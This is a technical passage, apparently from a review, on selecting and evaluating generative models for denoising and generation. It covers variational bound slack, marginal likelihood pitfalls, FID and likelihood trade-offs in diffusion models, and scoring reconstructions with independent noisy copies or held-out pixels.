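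Leong and colleagues tested the bound on models they had already trained on other images. Because the models' parameters were fixed, none could gain an advantage by fitting the noise in the test image.

Each model was a generator $G$, a neural network that turns a few latent variables $z$ into a picture $x = G(z)$. A bound written in terms of pictures needs the density $p(x \mid G)$. With 16 latent variables, however, the generator can reach only a 16-dimensional surface in the space of all pictures. Calculating the density there requires inverting $G$ and correcting for how much it stretches the surface at each point. To avoid this, they use a score called ELBOProxy:

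$$\mathrm{ELBOProxy}(G, q; y) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\left[\log p(y \mid G(z)) + \log p(z) - \log q(z)\right].$$

ELBOProxy provably equals the bound on pictures if $G$ is continuously differentiable and injective, meaning that no two values of $z$ produce the same picture. The stretching correction appears in both the log density of the pictures and the log density of the approximate posterior, so it cancels.

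If the generator $G$ is not injective, ELBOProxy is still a valid lower bound on $\log p(y)$, because it has the form of the ordinary bound for latent variables, but it can be looser. For example, if $G(z) = z^2$ and the prior is symmetric, $z$ and $-z$ give the same image. A $q$ that covers only positive values can match the posterior over images exactly, but it misses half the posterior over $z$, so the bound is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ below $\log p(y)$. A generator that can produce the same image from many values of $z$ may therefore score too low.

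The experiment used ten generators, each trained on clean images of one digit from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The test set had one image of each digit, with added Gaussian noise of variance 0.5. A separate $q$ was fitted for each of the 100 pairs of noisy image and generator. Every $q$ was a normalizing flow, a flexible distribution made by passing Gaussian noise through invertible network layers. The generators' design did not guarantee that they were injective.

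The generator for the correct digit had the best score for all ten images. The same was true in a harder task called phase retrieval, where the data were the noisy magnitudes of the image's Fourier transform, without the phases. *Image Reconstruction Without Explicit Priors* (Gao, Leong and colleagues, 2023), a shorter version of the work, reported correct choices for five digits.

Some scores were close, as with a noisy 4 for which the generators for 4 and 9 nearly tied, and both digits looked plausible given the noise. If the slack in the bounds is negligible and both models are equally probable beforehand, a lead of $\Delta$ nats means odds of $e^\Delta$ to 1. A lead of 1 nat gives odds of only about 2.7 to 1, and a user could average the two reconstructions using those odds as weights.

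Ten correct choices out of ten are good evidence that the score works in this setting, but are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. The task was also fairly easy, since a generator trained on zeros cannot produce a convincing 7. Choosing between two similar generators by the PSNR of their reconstructions would be a harder test. Also, someone without clean images could not have trained these candidates.

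### Bias towards models with little slack

*Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time-series models*, by Turner, Berkes and Sahani, studies a model small enough for exact calculation. The model has two hidden signals, each with a value at two moments. Each signal's second value is $\lambda$ times its first plus a random change, so a large $\lambda$ means the signals vary slowly. The data are the sum of the two signals at each moment, plus noise.

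If $q$ treats the two moments as independent, the bound gets looser as $\lambda$ grows, because the moments then depend more on each other. The table shows the consequences when the true $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the other parameters have the true values from one of their examples. The figures are averages in nats, and the last column gives the bound relative to the log-likelihood of the true model.

| Assumed $\lambda$ | Loss of log-likelihood | Slack | Relative bound |
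|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.645 | 0.180 | −0.825 |
| 0.74 | 0.216 | 0.480 | −0.696 |
| 0.90 (true) | 0 | 0.960 | −0.960 |

The bound peaks near $\lambda = 0.74$, and even at 0.50 it is higher than at the true value of 0.9. More data would not correct this, because these are averages per observation. Estimating the sum of the signals with $\lambda = 0.74$ instead of 0.9 also raises the squared error of the reconstruction by about 13%, a loss of 0.5 dB.

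A looser approximation is not necessarily worse, because the choice depends on how the slack changes from one candidate to the next. If $q$ also treats the two signals as independent of each other, the slack is about 0.1 nats larger at every $\lambda$ and the peak stays in the same place. Turner and colleagues found cases in which the loosest approximation gave the best estimate of the noise variance, because two opposite biases partly cancelled. That advantage disappeared when they estimated $\lambda$ and the noise variance together, and the biases were then often very large.

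Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026) proved in *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO* that the direction of the bias depends on the approximating family. Their proof is for Bayesian linear regression, which models each measurement as a weighted sum of features plus noise. The approximate posterior over the weights is Gaussian, and training also estimates the signal strength and the noise variance.

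They compared several restrictions on the covariance matrix of the weights. A diagonal matrix, which treats the weights as independent, makes the estimated signal-to-noise ratio too low and leads to underfitting. Adding a low-rank part, which captures a limited number of dependencies, still leaves the estimate too low. A low-rank matrix with almost no diagonal part makes the estimate too high and leads to overfitting, although they know of no one who has used such a matrix in practice.

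This happens, for example, when two features are identical, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. If each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the data add 10 to its precision, the exact posterior variance of the sum is $2/21 \approx 0.095$. The diagonal approximation gives $2/11 \approx 0.18$, because it ignores that errors in the two weights offset each other. The low-rank approximation gives about 0.004, because it makes one weight almost completely determined by the other. Training estimates the noise variance from the remaining misfit plus this uncertainty, so the diagonal approximation attributes too much of the data to noise.

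Harvey and colleagues confirmed these directions in simulations with 20 data points and 1,024 features. The bias disappeared as the rank approached the full 1,024. In a further experiment, more data also reduced it, as they expected from large-sample theory. Estimating the prior variance as well stopped the low-rank family from overfitting but did not fix the diagonal one. Their proofs cover only linear regression. In a denoising model, the bias of the diagonal family would make the picture too smooth.

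The same problem affects diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually restoring a completely corrupted sequence. Researchers corrupt the text in different ways, such as masking words or replacing them at random, and each method has its own latent variables and lower bound. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, conclude that comparing the bounds of models with different latent structures is unreliable. They do not measure the slack, which is generally too hard to compute, so they do not establish how often the rankings are wrong. Separately, they doubt that likelihood is the right measure of the quality of generated text.

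### When the exact marginal likelihood misleads

Removing all the slack would still leave a question about the marginal likelihood itself. The rules of probability split it into a series of predictions:

$$\log p(y_1, \ldots, y_n \mid M) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, M).$$

The first terms score predictions the model makes before it has learned much from the data, and these predictions depend heavily on the prior. But a user who wants a good reconstruction cares about the trained model.

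Suppose 100 measurements have a noise variance of 1 and an unknown mean. Model A has a narrow prior for the mean, centred on 0 with variance 0.01, and model B has a wide one with variance 10,000. The true mean is 0.4, and each half of the data also averages 0.4. The table gives log-likelihoods in nats, relative to a model that fixes the mean at zero.

| Model | Estimated mean | All 100 measurements | Last 50, given the first 50 |
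|---|---|---|---|
| A (narrow prior) | 0.2 | 3.65 | 2.52 |
| B (wide prior) | 0.4 | 1.09 | 3.65 |

Model A's log marginal likelihood is 2.6 nats higher, although model B estimates the mean much better. Model B loses several nats on the first measurement because its prior spreads the prediction over a huge range. After 50 measurements, the width of the prior no longer matters, and model B predicts the remaining measurements better.

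In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi and colleagues showed in 2022 that the marginal likelihood can correlate negatively with generalisation, meaning performance on new data. This matters for choosing between neural network architectures. They also found that tuning a model's settings by the marginal likelihood can lead to both underfitting and overfitting. As a partial remedy, they proposed the conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the early terms:

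$$\log p(y_{m+1}, \ldots, y_n \mid y_1, \ldots, y_m, M) = \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, M).$$

This is the score in the last column of the table, with $m = 50$. Lotfi and colleagues found that it agrees better with generalisation than the full marginal likelihood does. Unlike the full marginal likelihood, it depends on which data come first, so it makes sense to average over several orders. Its value also depends on $m$. The score is similar to testing a model on held-out data. For a single photograph, this requires some way of splitting the measurement.

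The conditional version is harder to bound. It equals the log marginal likelihood of all the data minus that of the first $m$ points. Subtracting one lower bound from another gives

$$\text{conditional log-likelihood} - \text{slack on all data} + \text{slack on the first } m.$$

The result can be too high or too low, so it is an estimate and no longer a bound.

### Making the comparison fairer

A sensible start is to use the same approximating family and training effort for every candidate, as Leong and colleagues did with their ten generators. This removes differences that come only from the choice of $q$. The slack can still differ, because one family can suit some models much better than others. In the time-series example, the slack ranged from 0.18 to 0.96 even though the family was the same for every $\lambda$.

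The next step is to reduce the slack. Harvey and colleagues mention importance-weighted bounds as a promising direction. Such a bound uses $S$ samples $z_1, \ldots, z_S$ from $q$ and averages them inside the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{p(y, z_s)}{q(z_s)}\right].$$

With one sample, this bound is the ordinary lower bound. Adding samples never lowers it, and under mild conditions it approaches the log-likelihood as the number of samples grows. In the earlier toy example with a single switch, $p(y,z{=}0) = 0.03$ and $p(y,z{=}1) = 0.01$. If $q$ gives each setting a probability of 50%, the slack is 0.144 with one sample, 0.072 with two and 0.013 with ten.

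The method fails if $q$ assigns zero probability to an important explanation. If $q$ puts all its probability on $z{=}0$, every sample has a weight of 0.03, and the slack stays at 0.29 for any number of samples. The lists that Drefs and colleagues use have the same problem, so lengthening them is a better way to tighten the bound than drawing more samples.

Simulated data make it possible to limit the slack from both sides. If a researcher draws $z$ from a model's prior and then generates $y$ from it, that $z$ is an exact sample from the posterior given $y$. Averaging over such samples gives an upper bound:

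$$\mathbb{E}_{p(z \mid y)}\left[\log\frac{p(y,z)}{q(z)}\right] = \log p(y) + \mathrm{KL}(p(z \mid y)\,\|\,q(z)) \;\geq\; \log p(y).$$

In the toy example with $q$ at 50%, the lower bound is −3.36 and the upper bound is −3.09, so the slack is at most 0.27. The upper bound is useful only if $q$ gives every setting nonzero probability, since otherwise it can be infinite.

Repeating this for each candidate shows roughly how much their slack differs, if the simulated data resemble the real data. If model A has 0.2 nats more slack per patch than model B, a bound that is 0.1 nats per patch higher for B on the real photograph is no reason to prefer B.

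## Choosing a model that will generate new samples

So far, a good model has meant one that restores a given picture well. Some users want new pictures instead, for example to study how a molecule's shape varies. Likelihood is a better guide to restoration than to generation. In denoising, the measurement fixes most of the picture, and the model only has to fill in what the noise hid. Generation starts without a measurement, so everything in a new sample comes from the model.

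### A good model mixed with noise

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, show how far likelihood and sample quality can part. Take a good image model with density $p$ and a bad one with density $q$, such as white noise, and mix them:

$$r(x) = 0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x).$$

Of every 100 samples from this mixture, 99 are noise on average. But $q(x)$ is never negative, so

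$$\log r(x) \geq \log p(x) - \log 100,$$

and the mixture loses at most 4.61 nats of log-likelihood per image. This limit stays the same however large the image is, while log-likelihoods grow with the number of pixels. On the 32 by 32 photographs in CIFAR-10, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats. The mixture would therefore still outrank almost any model worse than $p$.

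Conversely, a lookup table of training images, each with a trace of invisible noise, produces convincing samples but gives unseen images a very low likelihood. If the lookup table replaces the white noise in the mixture, 99% of the samples look real, and the log-likelihood again falls by at most 4.61 nats.

The less often quoted half of the argument is that the mixture with white noise still works well in applications such as denoising. Given a noisy image $y$, its posterior mean is a weighted average of the two components' posterior means. The weight of the good component is

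$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + 99\,e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = \log p(y) - \log q(y),$$

where $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ are now the densities that the components give to the noisy image. The table shows how quickly this weight approaches 1. The last column assumes that the two components' reconstructions differ by 50 brightness levels.

| Lead $\Delta$ of the good component (nats) | Weight of the good component | Change in the reconstruction (levels) |
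|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 49.5 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.9999998 | 0.00001 |

Even a small patch can produce a sufficient lead. Suppose that each clean 64-pixel patch has a single brightness, which varies between patches with a variance of 2,000, and that the noise variance is 2,500. The good component models this correctly, while the bad one treats the pixels as independent, each with the correct total variance of 4,500. The good component then leads by an average of 16.8 nats in log density, and at that lead the bad one has a weight of about five in a million. The argument depends on having many pixels, because with a single pixel the two components give identical densities and the good one keeps a weight of only 1%.

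The likelihood also counts denoising errors at heavier noise levels, where the mixture loses its 4.61 nats. The mixture denoises almost as well as the good model until the noise is so heavy that the lead shrinks to a few nats, so nearly all its excess error occurs at very heavy noise. A diffusion model begins generating at those noise levels, because it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

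### Measuring the quality of samples

A new sample has no original to compare it with, so PSNR does not apply. The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. A neural network called Inception, trained to classify photographs, first turns every image into a list of features. If the real images' features have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and the generated images' features have mean $\mu_g$ and covariance $\Sigma_g$, then

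$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower distance between the real and generated features is better. With a single feature, the distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated one has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.5, the distance is $0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29$, most of which comes from the lack of variety in the generated samples.

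The real images used to compute FID have to be clean, because a model that reproduced the noise perfectly would have an FID of zero against noisy ones. Urbański, della Maggiora and Yakimovich (2026), in *Noise-Robust Conditional Flow Matching*, trained an ordinary generator on noisy CIFAR-10 photographs. Its FID against clean photographs was 136, compared with 9.7 for their noise-corrected version. Against noisy photographs, the ordinary generator would probably have had the lower FID.

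FID values from different experiments are often not comparable, because they depend on the number of images. Computing FID from 10,000 images gives higher values than computing it from 50,000.

For text, researchers often replace the reference set with a reference language model and measure the probability it assigns to the generated text. This score, generative perplexity, also needs clean data to train the reference model, and it rewards repetitive text. Pynadath and colleagues show that a generator can lower its perplexity by a factor of $e^{\delta}$ by reducing its entropy by $\delta$, without getting closer to the reference distribution. Reducing entropy by 0.3, for example, lowers perplexity by 26%. They recommend varying the sampling temperature, which controls the entropy, and comparing models at equal entropy.

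### Likelihood and sample quality in diffusion models

Diffusion models show the same conflict in practice. Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*, attribute it to what the model learns at different noise levels. Denoising at heavy noise shapes a sample's overall structure, which mostly determines its realism, while likelihood is highly sensitive to fine pixel statistics, which the model learns at very light noise.

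One study combined two trained models, one with good image quality at heavy noise and one with a good likelihood at light noise. In one version, the likelihood model was used only when the noise standard deviation fell below about 0.002, or a quarter of a brightness level if pixel values run from −1 to 1. This still improved the likelihood on CIFAR-10 from 3.21 to 3.09 bits per colour value, about 255 nats per image. Nobody can see this change, yet the improvement is more than 50 times the number of nats a model loses when 99% of its samples are replaced with noise.

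*Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) examines the loss at each noise level separately. Even a perfect denoiser has some loss, so the paper subtracts an estimate of the lowest possible loss and studies the excess. Models with a large excess at heavy noise tended to produce poor samples. Among models with a small excess there, the excess at intermediate noise levels mattered more for sample quality. Around one critical level the relationship reversed, and models with a larger excess had a better FID. These models had a smaller excess at somewhat lighter noise. Adding up the loss over all noise levels hides such differences.

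In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) trained the same networks with seven optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights. Each task used one type of diffusion throughout, which avoids the problem of comparing bounds across different models. On photographs of faces, the optimizers' denoising errors on held-out images were almost identical throughout training, but their average final FID ranged from 6.3 to 15.3. FID also varied between restarts with the same optimizer. Three runs with AdamW, the standard optimizer, had a mean of 6.9 and a standard deviation of 0.7.

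The loss for faces was a reweighted denoising error, but for small molecules Bolatov and colleagues trained on a likelihood bound. They measured sample quality with a chemical counterpart of FID. The rank correlation between the bound and sample quality was −0.43, which means that the bound put 15 of the 21 pairs of optimizers in the wrong order. The optimizer with the worst bound produced the best samples. Seven optimizers are too few to establish a negative relationship, since unrelated rankings would disagree at least this much about one time in eight. The models' perplexities, calculated from the bound, also differed by less than 1%. As with the House restarts, the candidates had nearly equal bounds, but here their samples differed noticeably.

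Likelihood and sample quality can also move in opposite directions during a single run. In *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026), the experimenters trained a diffusion model on images of marine plankton. Its validation loss reached a minimum and then slowly rose, while FID kept improving. They stopped at 100 epochs because they wanted to use the network's internal features for classification, and further training no longer helped with that. Someone who wanted only realistic images would have continued. The improving FID may partly reflect memorisation, because a lookup table of training images would also have a good FID if the validation images are similar to them.

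*When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reports that averaging the outputs of diffusion networks improves the denoising loss but does not reliably improve FID. FID varied chaotically under random changes to a network's output that affected the loss about as much as averaging did.

Likelihood can still help in choosing a generator. A model with a very poor likelihood has usually learned little, and Pynadath and colleagues note that for large language models, likelihood is a useful indicator of how well a model will perform after further training. But among models that have all trained reasonably well, a user who wants good samples needs to measure sample quality directly.

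### Choosing a checkpoint by its energy

Some generative models do not provide a usable likelihood. An energy-based model assigns each image an energy $E(x)$, which is low for realistic images. Its density is $e^{-E(x)}/Z$, where $Z$ is the integral of $e^{-E(x)}$ over all possible images. This integral is generally too hard to compute. Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of generated ones.

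Zemouri (2026), in *Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection*, trained such a model on clean handwritten digits, together with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images. Zemouri did 13 runs from different random starts and compared four rules for choosing a checkpoint from each. One rule chose the checkpoint with the largest energy gap between training images and samples stored during training. Apart from a regularisation penalty, the energy model is trained to maximise this gap.

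| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | FID | Samples a classifier could not recognise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest energy gap | 8,790–20,593 | 2.2–11.2 |
| Last checkpoint | 5,068–16,161 | 1.9–19.0 |
| Best FID of samples stored during training | 7,743–10,386 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Best FID of newly generated samples | 2,834–4,589 | 2.1–4.8 |

The values are far above the usual FID scale because Zemouri computed the features with a digit classifier instead of Inception.

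The rule in the last row is an oracle because it selects checkpoints by the same measure reported in the results. Its good score is therefore little evidence for the rule, but it provides a baseline for how much worse the other rules do. Even the best checkpoint chosen by energy gap had nearly twice the FID of the worst checkpoint chosen by the oracle. The last checkpoint was sometimes almost as good as the oracle's and sometimes much worse. Zemouri concludes that the best model often came before the end of training.

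The energy gap is an ambiguous measure of quality. It can grow because the model has become better at distinguishing real images from generated ones, or because the generated ones have become worse. Some checkpoints with a large gap produced only a few kinds of digit. The gap is more closely related to recognising images unlike the training data, and the checkpoints that did this best were not always the best generators.

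### Generators trained only on corrupted data

Zemouri could compute FID at every checkpoint because clean digits were available. A user with only corrupted data cannot do this, and much still depends on clean images even in three recent methods for such data.

In each iteration of *DiffEM* (Hosseintabar, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the current diffusion model restores every corrupted image, and the next model trains on the restored images as if they were clean. The main experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs with 75% of their pixels deleted and ran for 21 iterations. The experiments on photographs of faces ran for 20 or 24, depending on how many pixels were missing. *DiffEM* fixes these numbers without giving a rule for choosing them, and computes FID against the uncorrupted photographs.

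Their theory appears to favour the last iteration. Let $D_k$ be the KL divergence from the true distribution of corrupted images to the one implied by the model after $k$ iterations. If $\pi_k$ is the model's distribution of clean images and $\varepsilon_k$ the error in training the next model, then

$$D_{k+1} \leq D_k - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1} \,\|\, \pi_k) + \varepsilon_k.$$

In nearly all the experiments, image quality declined after enough iterations, even though with perfect training the fit to the corrupted data would never get worse. The decline was mild with 75% of the pixels missing, but with heavy JPEG compression, the restored images had a worse FID after 21 iterations than after one.

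Training errors may accumulate, since each model learns from the previous model's output. The proof also assumes fresh corrupted images at every iteration, while the experiments reused the same ones. After severe corruption, the distribution of clean images may also no longer be identifiable, and then a good fit does not imply good samples. Hosseintabar and colleagues give this last explanation for the JPEG result. They tracked image quality over the iterations but not the fit to the corrupted data, so it is unclear whether the fit was still improving when quality fell. This decline can happen without the network copying noise from a single image, unlike the overfitting in deep image prior.

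Even with clean images for comparison, the choice of model can depend on the metric. On faces with half the pixels missing, DiffEM generated new images with a slightly better FID than an earlier method, 10.1 against 11.4. When the distance was computed with features from another network, DINOv2, the earlier method was clearly better, 186 against 345.

Urbański and colleagues use flow matching, in which a network transforms random noise into an image as a time variable $t$ runs from 0 to 1. A network trained on noisy photographs would generate noisy photographs, so they stop shortly before the end and use Tweedie's formula to estimate the clean image. The correction contains the factor $1/(1-t)$, so stopping later amplifies the network's errors. The table gives the FID on CIFAR-10 for several stopping times and noise levels, with pixel values from −1 to 1.

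| Stopping time $t$ | Factor $1/(1-t)$ | FID, noise 0.05 | FID, noise 0.10 | FID, noise 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.950 | 20 | 7.9 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| 0.975 | 40 | 7.1 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| 0.980 | 50 | 7.0 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| 0.990 | 100 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 34.3 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 6.4 | 15.1 | 85.3 |

All the values in a column come from the same trained network, so the training loss is the same for every stopping time. It can't be used to choose between them, even though a bad choice can multiply FID by nine.

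Urbański and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps and used a single stopping time, 0.98, in their main comparison with Ambient Diffusion, another method for corrupted data. They call the best time for each noise level an oracle result, because finding it requires clean images, and leave a rule based on corrupted data to future work. But clean images also influenced the choice of 0.98, which they describe as a good compromise across the results for different stopping times. The stopping time can change which method has the better FID. On faces with noise of 0.10, Ambient Diffusion had an FID of 9.4, while their method had 9.9 at 0.98 and 6.9 at the best stopping time.

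The best stopping time at each noise level was the same for CIFAR-10 and faces. A user who knows the noise level could therefore add the same noise to public photographs and use them to find a stopping time. Whether this works for very different images is uncertain. Urbański and colleagues also tested their method on simulated electron microscope images of an antibody, with up to 1,000 times as much noise as signal. For these images, they used the cautious value of 0.95. To compute FID, they reran the simulation without noise, which is impossible with a real microscope.

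Levac, Tamir and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization-Equivariant Diffusion Models*, train a denoiser with SURE, which estimates squared error from noisy data alone. SURE works at the measured noise level and above, but a diffusion model must also denoise at lower levels. They assume that scaling an image and its noise by the same factor should scale the denoised image by that factor. Darkened copies of the noisy images can then serve as training data for lower noise levels.

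Their training needs no clean images, but every published quality score requires them. They fixed the number of sampling steps and the noise level at which sampling stops, and did not describe how to choose these settings or a checkpoint using noisy data. SURE could compare checkpoints by squared error, but their results show why this would not be enough for someone who wants realistic images. They used the same denoiser on noisy photographs of faces to estimate the posterior mean in a single step and to draw a sample from the posterior step by step.

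| Output | PSNR (dB) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, trained on noisy images | 33.7 | 29.8 |
| Posterior sample, trained on noisy images | 32.8 | 22.6 |
| Posterior mean, trained on clean images | 34.2 | 32.8 |
| Posterior sample, trained on clean images | 33.1 | 19.9 |

The posterior mean has a smaller squared error than a posterior sample, but it looks too smooth because it averages over all the plausible details. A sample has only one plausible set of details, so it looks more realistic but is often wrong in particular pixels. An exact posterior sample has twice the expected squared error of the exact posterior mean, a loss of 3 dB, because the sample and the true image vary around that mean independently and by the same amount. The loss in Levac and colleagues' results was only 0.9 dB, which suggests that their samples vary less than exact ones would.

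## Scoring runs on noisy data they were not trained on

A user who wants an accurate reconstruction rather than new samples can compare the runs' squared errors without the clean picture. A second noisy picture of the same scene is enough if its noise is independent of the noise in the first and no run has trained on it.

### Comparing with a second noisy copy

Let $\hat{x}$ be a reconstruction made from the first picture, and let $y' = x + \varepsilon'$ be the second picture, whose noise has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in every pixel. Expanding the square gives

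$$\frac1n\lVert \hat{x} - y' \rVert^2 = \frac1n\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2 - \frac2n\langle \hat{x} - x,\, \varepsilon' \rangle + \frac1n\lVert \varepsilon' \rVert^2.$$

The middle term averages to zero because $\varepsilon'$ is independent of $\hat{x}$, and the last term averages to $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error against the noisy copy is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1n\lVert \hat{x} - y' \rVert^2\right] = \frac1n\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2 + \sigma^2.$$

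Since $\sigma^2$ is the same for every candidate, the candidate with the lowest expected error against the noisy copy also has the lowest error against the clean picture. The noise need not be Gaussian, and the user need not know its variance. The result does not depend on how each reconstruction was produced, so it applies to restarts, checkpoints and different models, even when they differ in slack or number of parameters.

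With one actual copy, the random terms do not vanish completely. Huang and colleagues bound them for independent noise whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the scores of all $T$ checkpoints in a run lie within a distance of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(T/\delta)}{n}}$$

of their expected values, so the error of the chosen checkpoint exceeds the lowest error by at most twice that distance. Four times as many pixels halve the distance. The number of candidates matters much less: with $\delta = 0.05$, going from 100 checkpoints to 10,000 increases it by only about a quarter.

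A comparison between two candidates is more precise than this bound suggests, because $\lVert\varepsilon'\rVert^2$ appears in both scores and cancels. If the two reconstructions have a root-mean-square difference of $d$, the comparison's remaining random error has standard deviation $2\sigma d/\sqrt{n}$. For the House image, with $\sigma = 50$ and $n = 65{,}536$ pixels, that is 0.39 when $d$ is 1 brightness level. The best and worst of the five House runs differed by about 0.4 in mean squared error, so a second noisy copy would rank those two correctly about 85% of the time. A gap of 1 dB is a difference of about 21 in mean squared error, and the second copy would almost always rank such a pair correctly.

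### Estimating the error itself

Because the score still contains the unknown noise variance, it can rank the runs on one image but cannot show whether the best of them is any good. Marcos Morales, Leibovich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Unsupervised Denoising Requires Unsupervised Metrics*, remove the constant with two more noisy copies. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are three copies that played no part in the reconstruction, their unsupervised mean squared error (uMSE) is

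$$\mathrm{uMSE} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[(a_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 - \frac{(b_i - c_i)^2}{2}\right].$$

The clean signal cancels in $b - c$, which leaves the difference between two independent noise terms. Half the square of that difference averages to $\sigma^2$, which is the amount to subtract. Using the uMSE in the usual PSNR formula gives an unsupervised PSNR.

The estimate is unbiased if the noise is independent across all pixels of the three copies and each pixel's mean is its clean value. If the largest pixel error and the first four moments of the noise also stay bounded, the estimate is consistent, meaning it converges to the true error as the number of pixels grows, and its variance is at most a constant divided by $n$. Gaussian noise and random variation in photon counts can satisfy these conditions, but noise that spreads across neighbouring pixels is not independent and violates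 them.

Subtracting an estimated noise variance adds random error. For a single image like House with a true mean squared error of 83, the uMSE has a standard deviation of about 20, so the PSNR is uncertain by roughly 1 dB. The added error does not affect a choice between runs scored on the same copies, because the same correction is subtracted from each score. One extra copy is enough to choose a run, and the other two are for reporting an absolute figure, preferably averaged over many images.

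Marcos Morales and colleagues tested the estimate on photographs with added Gaussian noise. They also tried a version that needs only one noisy image, which they subsample into several smaller images made of neighbouring pixels. The table shows some of their results for noise with a standard deviation of 50. The bilateral filter is a classical method, and the other methods are neural networks.

| Denoiser | True PSNR (dB) | Estimate from independent copies (dB) | Estimate from one subsampled image (dB) |
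|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 21.84 | 21.86 | 22.90 |
| DnCNN | 23.95 | 24.02 | 26.08 |
| DenseNet | 23.98 | 24.06 | 26.28 |
| Neighbor2Neighbor | 24.49 | 24.58 | 23.37 |
| UNet | 24.95 | 24.96 | 23.52 |

With independent copies, the estimates are within 0.1 dB of the truth and select UNet, the best denoiser. With one subsampled image, they select DenseNet, which is almost 1 dB worse, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph differ in true brightness as well as noise, and the formula cannot separate the two. The single-image version works much better on simulated electron microscope images, which are smoother relative to their pixel size. Its estimates there are within 0.15 dB of the truth and select the best of the four denoisers.

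Experimenters often average many noisy images instead to get a nearly clean reference. This takes far more data. At a noise level of 15, Marcos Morales and colleagues had to average more than 1,500 noisy images to match the accuracy their method reached with three. But in microscopy, even three more exposures do more damage to the sample.

Movies provide extra copies at no additional dose if the scene stays still between frames. *Atomic Resolution Observations of Nanoparticle Surface Dynamics and Instabilities* (Crozier, Leibovich and colleagues, 2024) used adjacent frames to compare denoisers on real electron microscope movies of platinum particles, for which no clean version exists. The paper's network, which combines several frames, had a higher unsupervised PSNR than Gaussian smoothing and another network trained only on noisy images.

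They checked that the noise was approximately independent across frames. The assumption of a constant scene is harder to satisfy because the particles' surfaces changed within the 13 milliseconds between frames. Where atoms move, an image halfway between two frames can score better against the next frame than a perfect reconstruction of the current one. The score is therefore least reliable at the surfaces, whose changes were the subject of the study.

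### Holding out pixels

If only one noisy image is available, the test data must come from that image. A simple way to get them is to leave randomly chosen pixels out of training and compare the reconstruction with them afterwards. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, the noise in the held-out pixels is independent of everything the run has learned.

In *A Validation Approach to Over-parameterized Matrix and Image Recovery*, Ding, Qin and colleagues (2022) used this method to choose when to stop deep image prior, which fits a network to a single noisy picture and eventually copies the noise. They held out 10% of the pixels, trained for 5,000 iterations and kept the picture with the lowest error on the held-out pixels. In an example with Gaussian noise, that picture had a PSNR of 30.15 dB and the best picture in the run had 30.20 dB, so the regret was 0.05 dB.

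Training on fewer pixels lowered PSNR more than the imperfect choice of stopping point did. Training on the whole image gave a best PSNR of 30.68 dB, so holding out pixels lowered the attainable quality by 0.48 dB. A user could recover some of this loss by retraining on all the pixels for the number of iterations chosen in the first run, although the best stopping point may shift.

The method also worked on an example in which 10% of the pixels had turned black or white. The chosen picture had 25.77 dB, and the best one had 25.90 dB. This noise does not have mean zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, a white pixel averages 0.95 with this noise and a black one 0.05. The held-out error therefore favours pictures with slightly too little contrast, but this bias evidently had little effect on the choice here.

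These results are experimental for deep image prior. Ding and colleagues prove a guarantee for a related problem, recovering a low-rank matrix from random noisy measurements with a model that has more parameters than it needs. They show that the checkpoint with the lowest held-out error recovers the matrix with an error of the best possible order.

Held-out pixels give a noisier test than a complete second picture. With $m$ of them, the random error in comparing two runs is at least $2\sigma d/\sqrt{m}$. For pictures that differ by 1 brightness level, this minimum rises from 0.39 with a complete second picture of House to about 1.2 with 10% of its pixels held out. The held-out pixels must also represent the rest of the image. If most of them lie in the dark background of a scan, they give little information about the tissue.

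The training loss has to ignore the held-out pixels. Huang and colleagues point out that setting them to zero and training on the result would teach the network to output zeros there. In a patch-based model like the one for House, ignoring a held-out pixel means removing it from all 64 patches that contain it.

Huang and colleagues give 2% of the pixels as an example of a suitable share to hold out, and they applied the method to medical images. On one set of brain scans with Gaussian noise, its average regret was 0.16 dB, compared with 2.67 dB for the running-variance rule, which stops when successive reconstructions change least. On another set with photon-counting (Poisson) noise, its average regret was higher than the rule's, at 4.49 dB compared with 2.93 dB.

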